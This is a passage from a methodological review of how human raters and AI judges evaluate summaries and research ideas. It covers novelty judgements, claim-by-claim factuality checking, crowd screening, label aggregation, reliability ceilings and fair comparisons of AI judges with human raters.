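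Hayashi and colleagues also tried to take earlier work into account by rewarding, during training, contribution summaries that were probable given the paper but improbable given the work it cites. The contribution and context summaries then shared slightly fewer words, but they also matched the corresponding sentences of the papers' real abstracts slightly less well. The software had access to the cited work only through the paper's own sentences about it, which are a poor substitute for the earlier papers.

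### Authors' claims and reviewers' assessments

Peer reviewers judge whether a claimed contribution is new. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) pairs the novelty claims in the introductions of 1,684 papers from a 2023 language technology conference with the reviewers' comments on novelty. Language models extracted both the claims and the comments, sometimes incorrectly. In the published example, they listed a remark that the paper is well written as a positive comment on novelty.

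In the same example, a reviewer adds information that a rater could not have learned from the introduction. The paper presents a new test of language models' knowledge of physical properties such as colour and size. Reviewers agree that the test is new, but one points out that newer models such as ChatGPT have much more knowledge of the physical world, so the findings may be less novel than they seem.

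Wu and colleagues then asked 19 language models to assess novelty from the authors' claims. Human reviewers scored 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely an assessment matches those claims, and 15 of the models scored higher when given only instructions, without examples or extra documents. Wu and colleagues explain that reviewers rely on their own knowledge and do not simply restate the introduction. A high score therefore does not show good judgement, since a model could earn it by repeating what the authors wrote.

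The models did much worse at raising the points that reviewers raised. The best, a model trained on peer reviews, covered 27% of them. Some of the gap may be ordinary disagreement, because a second human reviewer would not raise all of the first one's points either.

In a further check, four language technology experts chose which of two models had written the better novelty assessment for 100 samples. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72, but they could see the reviewers' comments. Their agreement shows that experts can recognise which assessment is closer to a given opinion. They might have agreed much less if they had judged the papers' novelty themselves.

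### Research ideas before and after the work

Experts can also judge novelty before anyone has carried out the research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and another model rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. Then 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them.

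The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. However, 37 of the 49 human writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also barely agreed on which proposals were good. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time on whether a proposal belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50% for guessing.

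In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not novel. These links are more useful than a score because other people can check them.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, chosen at random within their preferred topics. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the central method. A newly recruited panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table shows the average novelty scores of the same 43 ideas.

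| | Proposal | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| AI ideas (24) | 5.78 | 4.73 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by about a point while the human ideas' scores barely changed, and this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The human ideas ended slightly ahead, but that lead was not significant. A stricter second panel cannot easily explain the AI ideas' larger drop, since it should have lowered both groups' scores.

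One explanation is that the AI proposals sounded newer than they were. The first reviewers often found them vague, and a finished paper makes it easier to see that a method resembles an older one. Another is that disappointing results lowered the novelty scores, since the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell even further, by 1.88 points. A method can be new and still fail, so under this explanation the later novelty scores would be no more accurate than the earlier ones. Si and colleagues found that the second panel paid much more attention to experiments and results, which fits both explanations. Showing another panel the finished methods without their results would help distinguish between the two explanations.

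### Nine experts and an unstable standard

Experts judging business ideas face a similar problem, since they have to know which products already exist. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals based on patents. The researchers tried to make a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduce each expert's scores. Without any adjustment, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2%. The experts seem to have scored quite differently, although differences between the proposals they saw may have contributed to this gap.

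Innovativeness was the hardest of six qualities for the model to score as the experts did. Averaged over different amounts of training on the experts' scores, the model gave exactly the expert's score 4% of the time, compared with 36% for technical validity. Lin and colleagues suggest that judging innovativeness takes outside knowledge and personal values, but judging market size surely takes outside knowledge too, and there the model matched the expert 34% of the time. On a five-point scale, for example, random guessing would match 20% of the time, so 4% suggests that the model kept giving scores the experts rarely used. It might have scored every proposal too high, which would not show that the experts disagreed.

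The experts were also inconsistent over time. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are a rough guide at best. If experts change their minds this often, a single expert's score is a weak standard for judging innovativeness.

### What a novice can judge

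A novice can recognise new wording and, with the source at hand, most added information. A novice who has read the earlier articles can also tell what an update adds. The rater has the texts needed for these comparisons, but to judge whether a contribution is new to a field, a rater has to know or look up everything published before it.

Raters who lack this knowledge are more likely to call an old idea new than a new idea old, because they may not have seen the old idea before. Even experts rely on memory. One reviewer in the 2024 study of research ideas praised a proposal as "one that I have not heard of before". Such a remark is some evidence of novelty from a specialist who reads widely, but almost none from a novice. A group of novices could agree perfectly that an old idea is new because none of them had seen it before.

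A majority vote on novelty can be wrong even when the raters are specialists. Suppose an idea has appeared in one earlier paper, and each of three reviewers independently has a 70% chance of knowing that paper. There is a 22% chance that at most one of them knows it, in which case the majority calls the idea new, but only a 3% chance that none of them does. Researchers should therefore ask raters to name the closest earlier work, and check any paper they name before counting votes.

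None of these studies had experts and novices judge the novelty of the same summaries, so they do not show how far the two groups differ. To measure the difference, researchers could ask both groups which of two summaries reports the more novel contribution, and give half of each group the closest earlier papers to read first. If novices with those papers did as well as experts, researchers would need experts only to find the papers.

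## Judging factuality

Most researchers call a summary factual if its source supports every statement, but others mean that the statements are true. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people check long summaries, explained the difference to raters with a passage about vitamin C. According to the passage, chemists first produced the vitamin in 1933 and Albert Szent-Györgyi received a Nobel Prize in 1937. The passage also lists foods that contain vitamin C but omits apples.

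| Statement in a summary | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemists produced vitamin C in 1933 | Yes | Yes |
| Apples contain vitamin C | No | Yes |
| Szent-Györgyi won his Nobel Prize in 1955 | No, it contradicts it | No |

A summary can also be faithful to its source but false if the source contains a mistake. For example, the passage might wrongly give the year of the prize as 1973, and the summary might repeat that date.

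Krishna and colleagues told raters to mark the statement about apples as an error, because a summary should report what its source says. Researchers who test question-answering systems often want to judge whether an answer is true instead. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule for each standard. Under the support rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the truth rule, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. A correct answer that adds something true that the reference leaves out therefore fails the support rule but passes the truth rule.

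Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers under the truth rule and then had language models judge the same answers. Most models agreed better with the people when they too were instructed to judge truth instead of support. Human raters given a vague question about "factuality" have to choose between the same two rules, and may not all choose the same one.

### When subject knowledge helps and misleads

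Even under the support rule, raters need some knowledge to understand the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives the example of a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary includes the claim that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Golf fans know that the winner receives a green jacket, so they would call the claim supported. Other readers would not find six Masters wins in the story.

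Experts can also overlook an unsupported statement because they know it is usually true. Suppose a hospital record shows that a patient has started warfarin, a blood thinner, and the summary adds that the patient will have regular blood tests. A physician rating the summary may accept this because patients on warfarin normally have these tests. But perhaps nobody has arranged them, and a family doctor who trusts the summary might not arrange them either.

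Ding and colleagues created a separate category for sentences that the source supports only with the help of outside knowledge. On average across models, about 9% of the sentences in their collection of machine summaries fell into it. The raters, two graduate students in language technology, had to link to a web page that supplied the missing knowledge. As defined, the category covers both the green jacket, where outside knowledge explains the source's words, and the apples, where it replaces the source, so researchers who care about the difference would need to separate the two.

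Careful raters can disagree about some sentences. In another example from Ding and colleagues, a summary says that a factory "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source gives a date for the protests but not for the relocation. The sentence is correct if "in 2007" refers to the protests and unsupported if it refers to the relocation.

### Why "which is more factual?" is a poor question

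Suppose raters compare two summaries of a hospital stay. Summary A makes ten claims and gets one wrong. It tells the patient to take methotrexate every day instead of once a week, which can be fatal. Summary B makes three claims and gets the discharge date wrong by a day.

| Basis for comparison | Summary A | Summary B | More factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Share of claims that are wrong | 10% | 33% | A |
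| Possible harm | Death | Little or none | B |
| Free of errors? | No | No | Neither |

A rater could reasonably give any of these answers, and the recorded preference would not show which comparison the rater made or that both summaries contain an error. The rater may also have missed the errors, since crowd workers overlook many of them, especially in confidently written summaries.

Comparisons can still be useful for ranking systems, as best-worst choices were in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. But on the CNN and Daily Mail articles in that study, raters agreed poorly about individual summaries with either method (alpha was 0.16 for best-worst choices and 0.04 for ratings). When workers repeated their ratings a week later, their scores changed by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale. With both methods, raters must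 combine many small checks into one judgement without being told how.

### Checking one claim at a time

The alternative is to record the small checks themselves:

1. Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own.
2. Search the source for evidence about each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
4. Add up the marks.

For summary A, the result would be nine supported claims and one contradicted claim, and a physician could immediately see that the contradicted claim is the one about methotrexate.

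Software can now do much of the splitting. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 rewrote news summaries as separate sentences that a reader could understand without the rest of the text. A person checked 206 of these sentences and found 204 accurate. Krishna and colleagues split sentences further, at conjunctions and punctuation, because a single sentence often made several claims.

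Finding the evidence takes more work, especially when the claim is wrong. One passage is enough to confirm a claim, but to reject it, a rater must be sure that no passage supports it. Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source would help. They altered 50 claims in summaries of science fiction stories, for example by swapping names, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% correctly without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the highlighted sentences by hand. Automatic highlights saved time on the first five claims in a summary but not overall, probably because raters soon got to know the story. Most of the raters Krishna and colleagues questioned said they had to read the whole source anyway.

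Marking claims is easier when the source is short. In the study of news summaries, two people agreed on 87% of 269 sentences (kappa 0.67). In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors checked 129 facts from machine-written conclusions against long medical reviews and agreed on 69% (kappa 0.52). They agreed more often when they did the reverse, checking whether facts from the review appeared in the much shorter conclusion. A third doctor settled the disagreements.

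### What smaller units change

Krishna and colleagues compared claim-by-claim checking with ratings of whole summaries on 120 summaries of stories and biomedical articles, with three raters per summary under each method. A summary's claim-by-claim score was the share of its claims that the rater found supported. The table shows the average standard deviation of raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

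| Summaries | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers will vary less between raters than a single overall impression, even if the raters disagree about which claims are wrong. But the raters mostly agreed on individual claims. All three gave the same answer for 82% of the claims about stories and 74% of those about biomedical articles, compared with the 25% expected if they had tossed coins.

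Both methods put the systems in the same order, so a researcher who only wants a ranking may not need the extra work. But each ranking had only three items, two systems and the human-written summaries, and two rankings of three items will match by chance one time in six.

To reduce the work, raters can check a random half of the claims in each summary. These scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all the claims, but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. The tau is somewhat inflated because the full set includes the half that raters had checked. More importantly, this method would miss the methotrexate error half the time. Krishna and colleagues recognised that it might not suit summaries with very few errors, but considered this a minor problem because systems then made so many. The problem is more serious now, as Ding and colleagues found errors in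 only about 6% of GPT-5's sentences.

### Adding up the marks

Under many benchmarks, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give one verdict on a whole summary accept it if most of it is right. The four benchmarks they studied had no human marks for single sentences, so the researchers had five open language models mark each sentence. They then combined each summary's marks both by the strict rule and by averaging. A summary with one wrong sentence in three scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average.

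On two of the benchmarks, the average matched the original verdicts better than the strict rule did, whichever of the five models marked the sentences. On the other two, it did so for three of the models. The result on one of the first two benchmarks is weak evidence about people, because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator.

The other, a collection of summaries from outside CNN and the Daily Mail, is more convincing. In 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, all five models flagged at least one sentence. A person then reviewed 28 of the flagged sentences and confirmed errors in 22.

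The raters may have made these errors by averaging, but raters who apply the strict rule and overlook many errors would produce a similar pattern, because they are more likely to notice at least one error in a summary that has several. Either way, a "faithful" verdict on a whole summary does not mean that someone checked every sentence.

When raters mark each claim separately, researchers can apply the strict rule, report an error rate, or do both. They still have to decide how much each error counts. Krishna and colleagues gave all claims equal weight, but noted that some matter more, such as a medical summary's claims about the treatment and its outcome.

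### Screening crowd workers

SummEval's crowd workers seem to have mistaken a repeated word for a factual error, but Narayanan warns against using that study to compare the skill of crowd workers and researchers, because only the researchers had a second round. Krishna and colleagues ran a more direct test, using errors they had inserted themselves. Mechanical Turk workers with the platform's "Master's" qualification judged 62% of claims correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience judged 90% correctly. The claims were about the plots of science fiction stories, so the freelancers' advantage came from careful reading rather than subject knowledge.

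Crowd workers can do useful work if they are screened more strictly. For *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Dreyer, Liu and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to collect judgements of more than 14,000 summaries. Only workers with a good record could take a test on finding factual errors, and 15% of them passed. Those who passed judged one sentence from each summary, shown beside the nine most similar sentences from the source, and had to explain any error they reported. Dreyer and colleagues also mixed in summaries with known answers and replaced the work of anyone who got too many wrong.

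When Dreyer and colleagues made a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles use more of its own wording, the share of summaries that crowd workers judged factual fell from 95% to 77%. The researchers also sent 600 summaries to the crowd twice, several weeks apart, and the share judged factual was 91.2% the first time and 92.0% the second.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the crowd with news editors, who had already judged seven sets of 150 summaries after reading each summary and article in full. Across the seven sets, the share of summaries the crowd judged factual had a correlation of 0.88 with the share the editors judged factual. With only seven points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.98. The correlation also doesn't show whether both groups found errors in the same summaries. The evidence therefore supports using a screened crowd to estimate how often a system makes mistakes,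 but not to decide whether a particular summary is safe to use.

Lighter screening is still common. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, accepted workers with 50 approved tasks and a 90% approval rate. The workers' average factuality scores for four versions of a summarisation system and for the human-written summaries were all between 4.57 and 4.87 out of 5. Perhaps nearly all the summaries were accurate, but workers who had not checked them could have given the same scores. Including a few deliberately false summaries would have helped show which explanation was right.

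Raters with relevant training and plenty of time can agree closely even on very long sources. In *LongNovel* (2026), 16 specialists in Chinese language and literature identified false sentences in summaries of novels and explained what was wrong, with no strict time limit. Kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for several other types, including wrong numbers and invented events. The specialists worked on pairs of summaries, which made claims easier to cross-check. Seeing two summaries side by side may therefore help raters find errors, even though a preference is a poor way to record them. The study had no novice group for comparison, so it is unclear how much the literary training contributed.

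### When physicians disagree

Medical training alone does not make someone a reliable judge of factuality. In *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020) had five versions of a program summarise groups of medical trials. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it agreed with the conclusions of a Cochrane review of the same trials. These scores do not measure whether a summary was true or supported by the trial reports the program had read, because the reviewers may have weighed the evidence differently from those reports.

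Wallace and colleagues tried three raters with medical training. They rejected two, who gave high scores to every summary, including some that plainly contradicted the review. The third, a physician, agreed reasonably well with one of the authors, also a physician, on summaries for ten reviews. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.54. On summaries for another ten reviews, the kappa was only 0.04, and the author scored them 1.62 points higher on average.

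The physicians disagreed much more about how to score than about medicine. Often the review included both a lack of reliable evidence and a possible benefit, while the summary mentioned only the lack of evidence. The instructions did not specify how much to deduct for this omission. Clearer rules would probably have helped more than further medical training.

The two physicians broadly agreed on which versions of the program were better. For example, both gave higher average scores to one version when key passages in the trial reports were marked. The hired physician's average was 3.46 with the marks and 2.92 without them, and the author, who rated fewer summaries, averaged 3.70 and 3.35. Their agreement doesn't establish whether any version was good enough, because that depends on how strict the rater is. The hired physician scored between 34 and 54 of each version's 100 summaries above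 3, and a more lenient rater could have scored many more above 3.

### A factuality score that includes omissions

Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, compared experts' factuality ratings with automatic metrics and GPT-4. Two people with advanced degrees in biomedical fields compared each summary of a group of medical studies with the abstracts of ten of those studies. They rated from 1 to 5 how accurately the summary reflected each abstract's main claim.

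A summary that leaves out a study cannot reflect that study's claim, so this question also measures coverage. Lower coverage probably explains why the human-written Cochrane summaries scored lowest, at 2.30, compared with 2.62 to 3.27 for the language models' summaries, since Cochrane's writers are unlikely to have made more factual errors than the models. The writers had more reason to report overall findings without describing every study, while the models worked from a list of one-sentence claims, one per study.

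The results for the metrics also fit this explanation. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.59 with a form of ROUGE that measures how much of the source's wording a summary repeats, but only weakly with several metrics designed to detect unsupported statements. Hsu and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics cannot replace experts, but the metrics designed to detect unsupported statements may have measured something different from what the experts rated.

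GPT-4's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, with a weighted kappa of 0.35. The paper reports the experts' agreement with each other on factuality as 0.52 in one place and 0.69 in another, so it is hard to tell how far GPT-4 fell short. GPT-4's average factuality score is also identical to its average coverage score for each of the seven kinds of summary. Either GPT-4 treated the two questions as one, or someone copied a column by mistake.

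Hsu and colleagues found no correlation between these factuality ratings and the preferences of another group of experts, which shows that preferences cannot replace a factuality check. The result does not show that these experts were indifferent to false statements, because the ratings also penalise omissions.

### Dividing the work between readers and experts

Checking factuality often requires time and access to the source more than subject knowledge. A careful reader can see that a summary has swapped two names or changed a number. A test with known errors identifies such readers better than a medical degree or a record on a crowdsourcing platform. The test should also include true statements that the source does not support, since experts may be especially likely to accept them.

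Raters who pass a screening for careful reading may still not know what a technical term means or which error could kill a patient. They can look up some of what they don't know, as Ding and colleagues' raters did, but only if they notice the gap in their knowledge. A reader who does not know the difference between relative and absolute risk may approve a sentence that confuses the two. Subject knowledge also helps raters judge whether a claim is fully supported, as with the citations in Hwang and colleagues' study, and whether a claim is true when the source may be wrong.

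Researchers could therefore ask screened readers to check every claim and pass the doubtful ones to a domain expert, who would also rate the severity of each confirmed error. If 9% of sentences depend on outside knowledge and another 6% contain errors, as in Ding and colleagues' figures, the expert would see about one sentence in seven. The share would probably be higher for medical texts. The expert should also check a random sample of the claims that the readers approved, because these are likely to include errors that only an expert would notice.

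## From individual judgements to ground truth

Several raters usually judge each summary, but a meta-evaluation needs a single score for each summary or a single winner for each pair. Researchers can average the scores, take the majority's choice, have someone settle the disagreements (adjudication), or keep only the items on which all raters agreed. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that removing disagreement in such ways assumes that every item has a single correct answer.

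### What each method throws away

An average hides how divided the raters were. If five raters give one summary scores of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, and another 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, both average 3.4, but two raters found the first summary nearly worthless and nobody thought that of the second. A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a summary that wins by three votes to two gets the same label as one that wins by five to zero.

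Adjudication replaces the original answers with one person's opinion on the items where opinion matters most. Discussion can have a similar effect, and may have done so among SummEval's researchers. If researchers publish only the final labels, readers can't tell which ones were in doubt.

Keeping only unanimous items gives the cleanest labels but discards the most data. Suppose one summary in every pair really is better, and each of three raters independently picks it 80% of the time.

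| Method | Pairs kept | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100% | 80% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 90% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 52% | 98% |

The unanimous pairs in this example are a random sample, but in practice they are mostly the easy ones, because raters disagree more often on close pairs. A metric tested only on unanimous pairs will therefore look better than it would on the close decisions that developers often face.

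### Who casts the votes

A pooled vote also depends on how many raters of each kind the researchers recruit. Suppose experts choose summary A over summary B 70% of the time, and novices do so 35% of the time. If experts cast a share w of the votes, A wins when

0.70w + 0.35(1 − w) > 0.50

which means that w must be above 0.15 / 0.35, or about 43%.

| Votes from experts | Votes from novices | Share for A | Winner |
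|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 38.5% | B |
| 40% | 60% | 49.0% | B |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | A |
| 80% | 20% | 63.0% | A |

The raters' opinions are the same in every row, so the winner depends on how the raters were recruited. Collecting ten times as many votes in the same proportions would only make the result look more certain.

The simplest remedy is to report the two groups separately. If a developer needs a single figure, the groups should be weighted by their proportions among the summary's intended readers, not among the raters who were easiest to hire. If one in five readers is an expert, A would get 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 42% of the vote, so B should win. Researchers should choose the weights before they see the votes, because in this example the weights determine which summary wins.

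Statistical models that give more weight to competent raters can make the problem worse. Many of them, like the one used for CrowdRAG-25, estimate competence partly from how often a rater agrees with the others. In a pool of mostly novices, an expert with unusual but well-founded opinions may look incompetent.

### How noise hides a good metric

Even when all the raters apply the same standard, their random errors lower the correlation between their ratings and a metric's scores. If the errors are independent,

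observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × metric reliability)

Suppose a metric always gives the same text the same score, so its reliability is 1, and its true correlation with what the raters are trying to measure is 0.8. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.49, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.49 = 0.56. With the same ratings, even a metric with a true correlation of 1 would reach only 0.70.

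A reliability of 0.49 is realistic for a single rater. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), individual human ratings had reliabilities between 0.49 and 0.55, and only the averaged ratings had acceptable reliability. The next table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to show how results for the same metric change when researchers average ratings from more people.

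| Raters per summary | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

A developer who compared a correlation of 0.56 from one study with 0.76 from another might pick the second metric, although the two could be equally good. Some ratings need many raters to be reliable. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, estimated that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item for judgements made out of context and 25 to 29 for judgements made in context.

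Researchers can also correct the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root of the reliabilities. The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. Wrongly estimating the reliability in the first row at 0.36, for example, would give a corrected correlation of 0.56 / 0.6 = 0.93 instead of 0.80. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this inflation and caps corrected values that exceed 1.

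The formula also fails if the metric and the raters make the same mistakes. If both give higher scores to longer summaries regardless of content, their scores can correlate highly even though neither measures quality well. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers' ratings averaged by occupation had a reliability of only about 0.09, which implies a ceiling of about 0.30. The paper notes that this ceiling depends on assumptions about the errors.

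Adding raters reduces this noise but does not remove a difference in standards between experts and novices. If the true opinions of the two groups correlated at 0.3, a metric that reproduced the experts' opinions perfectly would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with the novices' ratings, however many novices took part.

SummEval is an extreme case because its two panels' ratings were almost unrelated. Narayanan found that an AI judge's scores followed the researchers' ratings fairly well but had a correlation of at most 0.07 with the crowd's. Correcting for noise raises that only to 0.08. Both panels would have passed a reliability check. Whatever went wrong with the crowd's ratings, the example supports Narayanan's advice to name the panel whenever reporting a judge's agreement with humans.

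### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers are divided on whether they should try to remove disagreement between raters. In the traditional view, which *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises, each item has one correct label and disagreement is noise. Critics reply that some items are ambiguous and that people with different beliefs or backgrounds can reasonably answer differently. They cite a study in which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked people whether one sentence follows from another. The study found disagreements that persisted as more ratings were collected and that noise alone could not explain.

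*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and calls majority voting a source of discrimination, because the largest group of raters overrules the others. Its main examples are judgements of toxic or unsafe language, where belonging to a targeted group can affect what a person notices. It is less obvious that age or race should affect which summary of a biography someone prefers.

*Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race* (Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2021) tested this with the opening paragraphs of 975 Wikipedia biographies. American workers on Mechanical Turk compared summaries by TextRank, an algorithm from 2004, with those by MatchSum, a leading system from 2020. Both select whole sentences from the source. The table shows some groups' preferences, excluding raters who chose neither system.

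| Raters | Preferred TextRank | Preferred MatchSum |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 30 or over | 37.9% | 56.5% |
| Women under 30 | 48.1% | 45.4% |
| Men aged 30 or over | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Men under 30 | 39.6% | 53.1% |
| Black raters under 30 | 49.0% | 43.1% |

Jørgensen and Søgaard report that younger women and younger Black raters significantly preferred the older system, TextRank (p < 0.01). But younger women probably cast about 300 of the roughly 2,000 votes, so TextRank's lead of less than three points among them could easily be chance. The 11-point gap in support for MatchSum between younger and older women is harder to explain by chance, if the votes were independent. The groups may well have differed in their preferences, but the study doesn't establish that any of them preferred TextRank. The published results for white raters also need checking, because they are identical for those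 under 30 and those aged 30 or over.

The researchers looked for features of the summaries that predicted each group's choices. Younger women and younger Black raters preferred TextRank, and this preference was associated with the inclusion of the biography's first sentence, which TextRank included twice as often as MatchSum. That sentence usually identifies the person, so preferring it is sensible rather than careless. But the researchers did not test this explanation by adding the sentence to MatchSum's summaries.

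Reference summaries depend on people's backgrounds too. When other workers picked the three most important sentences of each biography, MatchSum's summaries had a ROUGE score of 0.44 against the choices of white men and 0.35 against those of other men. A developer's ROUGE score would thus depend on who had made the references.

Jørgensen and Søgaard reject the idea, which they attribute to Gillick and Liu, that lay people's divergent opinions disqualify them as raters. They think the variation comes from social differences. Some of it surely does, but many of Gillick and Liu's workers rushed through the task, and their disagreements are weak evidence of such differences.

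When raters disagree, a researcher can tell careless answers from real preferences by asking each rater to judge the same pair again. Careless answers change, while real preferences should mostly stay the same. If members of a group also agree with each other more than with outsiders, the group's preference is worth reporting separately.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey and Gauch (2025) developed a statistical model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove unreliable answers while preserving systematic differences between groups. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered those answers more accurately than traditional methods did. Researchers still have to know which groups matter. For a discharge summary, whether a rater is a patient or a physician probably matters more than whether they are under 30.

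### Texts that divide experts

Ambiguous texts or vague instructions can also cause recurring disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* studied both, although its texts were political documents rather than summaries. Three doctoral students, who also wrote the study, and 13 language models answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a security issue.

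For two of the topics, the researchers also recruited five experts with doctorates in political science. Each expert judged 20 texts, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The table shows how often two members of the same group gave the same answer.

| Group | Texts on which the models agreed | Texts that divided the models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 93% | 60% |
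| Doctoral students | 93% | 60% |
| Language models | 99% | 57% |
| Crowd workers | 60% | 66% |

The researchers used the models' agreement to choose the texts, so that agreement had to fall. The selection did not force the experts' agreement to fall too, so its drop to 60% is evidence that the same texts are hard for people and models. Two people answering by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. With so few texts, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a single expert's answer is clearly a poor choice of ground truth for the difficult ones.

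Better instructions can resolve some of these cases. For another topic, the researchers wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then classified the same 100 texts again, and their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Part of the gain may have come from having seen the texts before and writing the new rules themselves, so a test with new texts and new coders would be more convincing.

For cases that remain ambiguous, the study suggests calculating a range instead of forcing a label. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as a "no" and the upper end counts every one as a "yes". The same method would work for pairs of summaries. Suppose raters clearly prefer A in 48 of 100 pairs and B in 32, and the other 20 could reasonably go either way. Dropping those 20 gives A a win rate of 48 / 80 = 60%. But the range for all 100 pairs is 48% to 68%, so the evidence does not settle which system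 is better. If A had clearly won 55 pairs, it would be ahead however the ambiguous pairs were decided.

### Choosing a metric

Once researchers publish their labels, others use them to choose metrics for new studies. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 small language models on 2,000 articles. To choose a metric, they checked three candidates against human ratings from three collections, including SummEval. BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a summary's wording is to that of a reference summary, performed best. At the system level, it had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.74 with human relevance ratings and 0.59 with coherence ratings.

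These correlations are based on reference summaries written by larger language models. With the collections' original references, the correlation for relevance was only 0.43. Xu and colleagues then used BERTScore to rank the 19 models on both qualities, so their ranking depends partly on ratings that three researchers gave to much older systems.

A high correlation with human ratings does not prove that a metric measures the quality being rated. Ernst and colleagues, as described by Dai and colleagues, tested metrics that compare summaries with references. Several correlated well with SummEval's ratings of fluency and consistency. But when the researchers ruined the grammar by reducing every verb to its dictionary form, or replaced people's names with wrong ones, the metrics failed to detect the damage. The metrics may have correlated with the ratings only because systems that did well on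 one quality tended to do well on others.

A metric's correlation with human judgements also depends on the range of systems compared. According to Dai and colleagues, recent papers on CNN and Daily Mail summaries reported an average improvement of 0.5 points on the simplest form of ROUGE. Among systems that close together, ROUGE had almost no correlation with human judgements. It ranked systems correctly when they were five or ten points apart, and these large gaps account for its respectable correlation on standard benchmarks.

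### When an AI judge reaches "human level"

Researchers often say that an AI judge has reached human level when it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. This comparison is unfair if they test the judge against a majority but the people against individuals, because a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pairs. An equally accurate AI judge would match the majority of three such raters on 74% of pairs, so it would seem better than the raters.

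*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a study of images, compares an AI judge with both the majority label and individual human raters. The judge matched the majority 68% of the time, while any two of the four raters gave the same label 58% of the time on average. Against individual raters, the judge's kappa averaged about 0.56, close to the raters' own average of 0.53. This second comparison is fairer, and it suggests that the judge was about as good as another human rater.

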